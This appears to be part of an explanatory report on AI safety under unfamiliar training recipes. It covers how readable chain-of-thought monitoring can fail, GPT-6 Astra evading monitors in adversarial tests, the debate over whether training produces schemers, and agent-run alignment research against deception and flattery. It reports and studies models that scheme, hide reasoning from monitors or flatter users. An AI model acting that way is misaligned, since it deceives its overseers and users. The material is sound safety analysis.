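### Readable reasoning

Developers can check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage, but this works only if the model needs the text for its computation. It also helps if graders reward the answer without seeing the reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it is computing.

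Architecture affects the first condition. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can compute more before writing the next word. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. In the model card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* (2026), OpenAI describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect problems from Astra's chain of thought. At most output lengths, Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

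Looping may not have caused the decrease, because the two models probably differ in many other ways. The experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

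Less readable reasoning also does not mean worse behavior. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to. But it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. Still, future evidence of good behavior will have to come from sources other than readable reasoning.

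An automated recipe search could unintentionally make this problem worse. If looping improves loss or benchmark scores, a search that measures only those will select it, regardless of its effect on readability. A search could also require monitorability, but the agents would then have an incentive to satisfy the particular test used to measure it.

### Inductive bias and scheming

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it wants to gain power later for goals of its own. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. Several of the arguments he discusses depend on which model training produces when several would score equally well.

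The counting argument has three steps:

1. To score well in training, a model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now is useful for nearly all of them.
3. There are therefore more kinds of high-scoring schemers than of other high-scoring models, so without a reason to think otherwise, training has a substantial chance of producing one.

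According to the simplicity argument, if almost any goal can lead to scheming, a schemer's goal can be very simple, and training may favor simple goals. Carlsmith thought this advantage was probably small. A schemer also has to work out why good behavior serves its goal, which takes computation that a model with the intended goal can avoid.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Suppose a network has learned its training examples and must sort ten new inputs into two classes. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. Yet networks often do well on new inputs, so the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which one training finds. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps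 0.1% or less.

Their example refutes a count that gives every solution equal weight, but it does not show which goals training favors. A defender of the counting argument could count parameter settings instead of functions, or give simpler solutions more weight. Either count could be consistent with ordinary generalization and still include many schemers. The disagreement is then about inductive bias, and the theorems on implicit bias do little to resolve it because they describe the margins of classifiers, not goals.

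Carlsmith also considers arguments about the path that training takes, and these depend more directly on gradient descent. The following table separates the premises.

| Premise | Does it depend on SGD or similar methods? |
| --- | --- |
| Schemers can score as well as models with the intended goal | No, it can hold whenever training scores only behavior |
| Kinds of models that are more numerous are more likely to result | Not specifically, but architecture and optimizer determine the right way to count |
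| Training favors simple goals | Partly, since the strength of simplicity bias varies with the optimizer |
| Turning a model with imperfect goals into a schemer is the easiest way to improve its score | Yes, because "easiest" means a small change to the current weights |
| Training leaves a schemer's goals alone once it scores well | Mostly, because it assumes that updates stop changing the goals when the score cannot improve |

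A recipe that evolved whole networks by selection could make larger jumps, which would weaken the fourth premise, but the first would still hold. Replacing SGD with Adam or Muon would be a much smaller change, since both still improve the current weights step by step, but it could alter which simple features the network learns first. An unfamiliar recipe therefore gives no general reason to expect more or less scheming, but it makes estimates based on SGD's biases less reliable.

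### Whether alignment research carries over

How much current alignment research would help with a very different kind of AI depends on what each method requires. Black-box evaluations require only a system's inputs and outputs, so researchers could run most of them unchanged. They could also repeat many training experiments, such as teaching a system one narrow bad behavior and testing whether it also behaves badly in other situations.

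Interpretability methods might carry over in part to systems trained with unfamiliar recipes. Many current tools break a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at once. This could still work, because any system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for a given task. If different systems also develop similar representations, researchers might translate an unfamiliar system's internal states into those of a language model they already understand. Research on chains of thought would carry over poorly, since a new system might have no readable reasoning.

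Even if researchers can run an existing evaluation on a model trained with an unfamiliar recipe, the result may not mean the same thing as it does for a standard model. Suppose a short test predicts whether standard language models will flatter users in long conversations. A model that generalizes differently could pass the test and still flatter users later. Researchers would have to check again whether the test predicts behavior in use, which takes more work than running it.

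Researchers disagree about whether a new paradigm would make current work obsolete. Some think much of the progress in machine learning consists of many small, nearly independent improvements to data, architecture and optimizers, which later systems often keep. They think AI systems might take over alignment research before any new paradigm arrives, and that people could decide whether to trust those systems without being able to judge every result. Others think paradigm changes before superintelligence are practically certain, and expect work on small problems within the old paradigm to lose most of its value. They also think people who do not understand what generalizes across paradigms could accept AI-written research that looks good but fails on the next kind of system.

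The shift to reasoning models gives some support to both sides. Black-box evaluations still worked after it, and it made monitoring long reasoning possible. That monitoring may now be losing value after a further change in architecture. But both the earlier and later models were language models, so the shift is weak evidence about a system that does not start from human text.

### Automated alignment research

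AI agents could shorten the delay between a new recipe and new safety measures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents proposed training methods and applied them to models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training for about 30 minutes per attempt. They tried to improve the models' scores on several benchmarks at once without significantly reducing general ability.

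For all ten problems, the top method improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The improvement remained when the researchers applied a leading method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They had used that benchmark to choose these methods, so a separate test with simulated conversations is better evidence. The treated models did better than the untreated ones in almost all of those comparisons.

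Testing on the larger models shows whether a method works at another size, not whether it works under a new recipe. Like the small models, they learned from human text before developers tuned them into assistants. A test of the recipe would apply the same method to models of the same size pretrained with different optimizers or architectures. Most of the methods also followed existing research on ordinary language models. For flattery, 98% used one established approach, training the model on its own non-flattering answers.

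The search procedure may carry over to new recipes better than the methods it found. Each search ran for at most 48 hours, so a laboratory could repeat it for a new recipe. In an early test of this idea, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

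Repeating the search helps only with problems that the benchmarks detect. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that there may be no benchmark for new or rare failures. An unfamiliar recipe is more likely to produce such failures, and the agents would have no score for detecting them.
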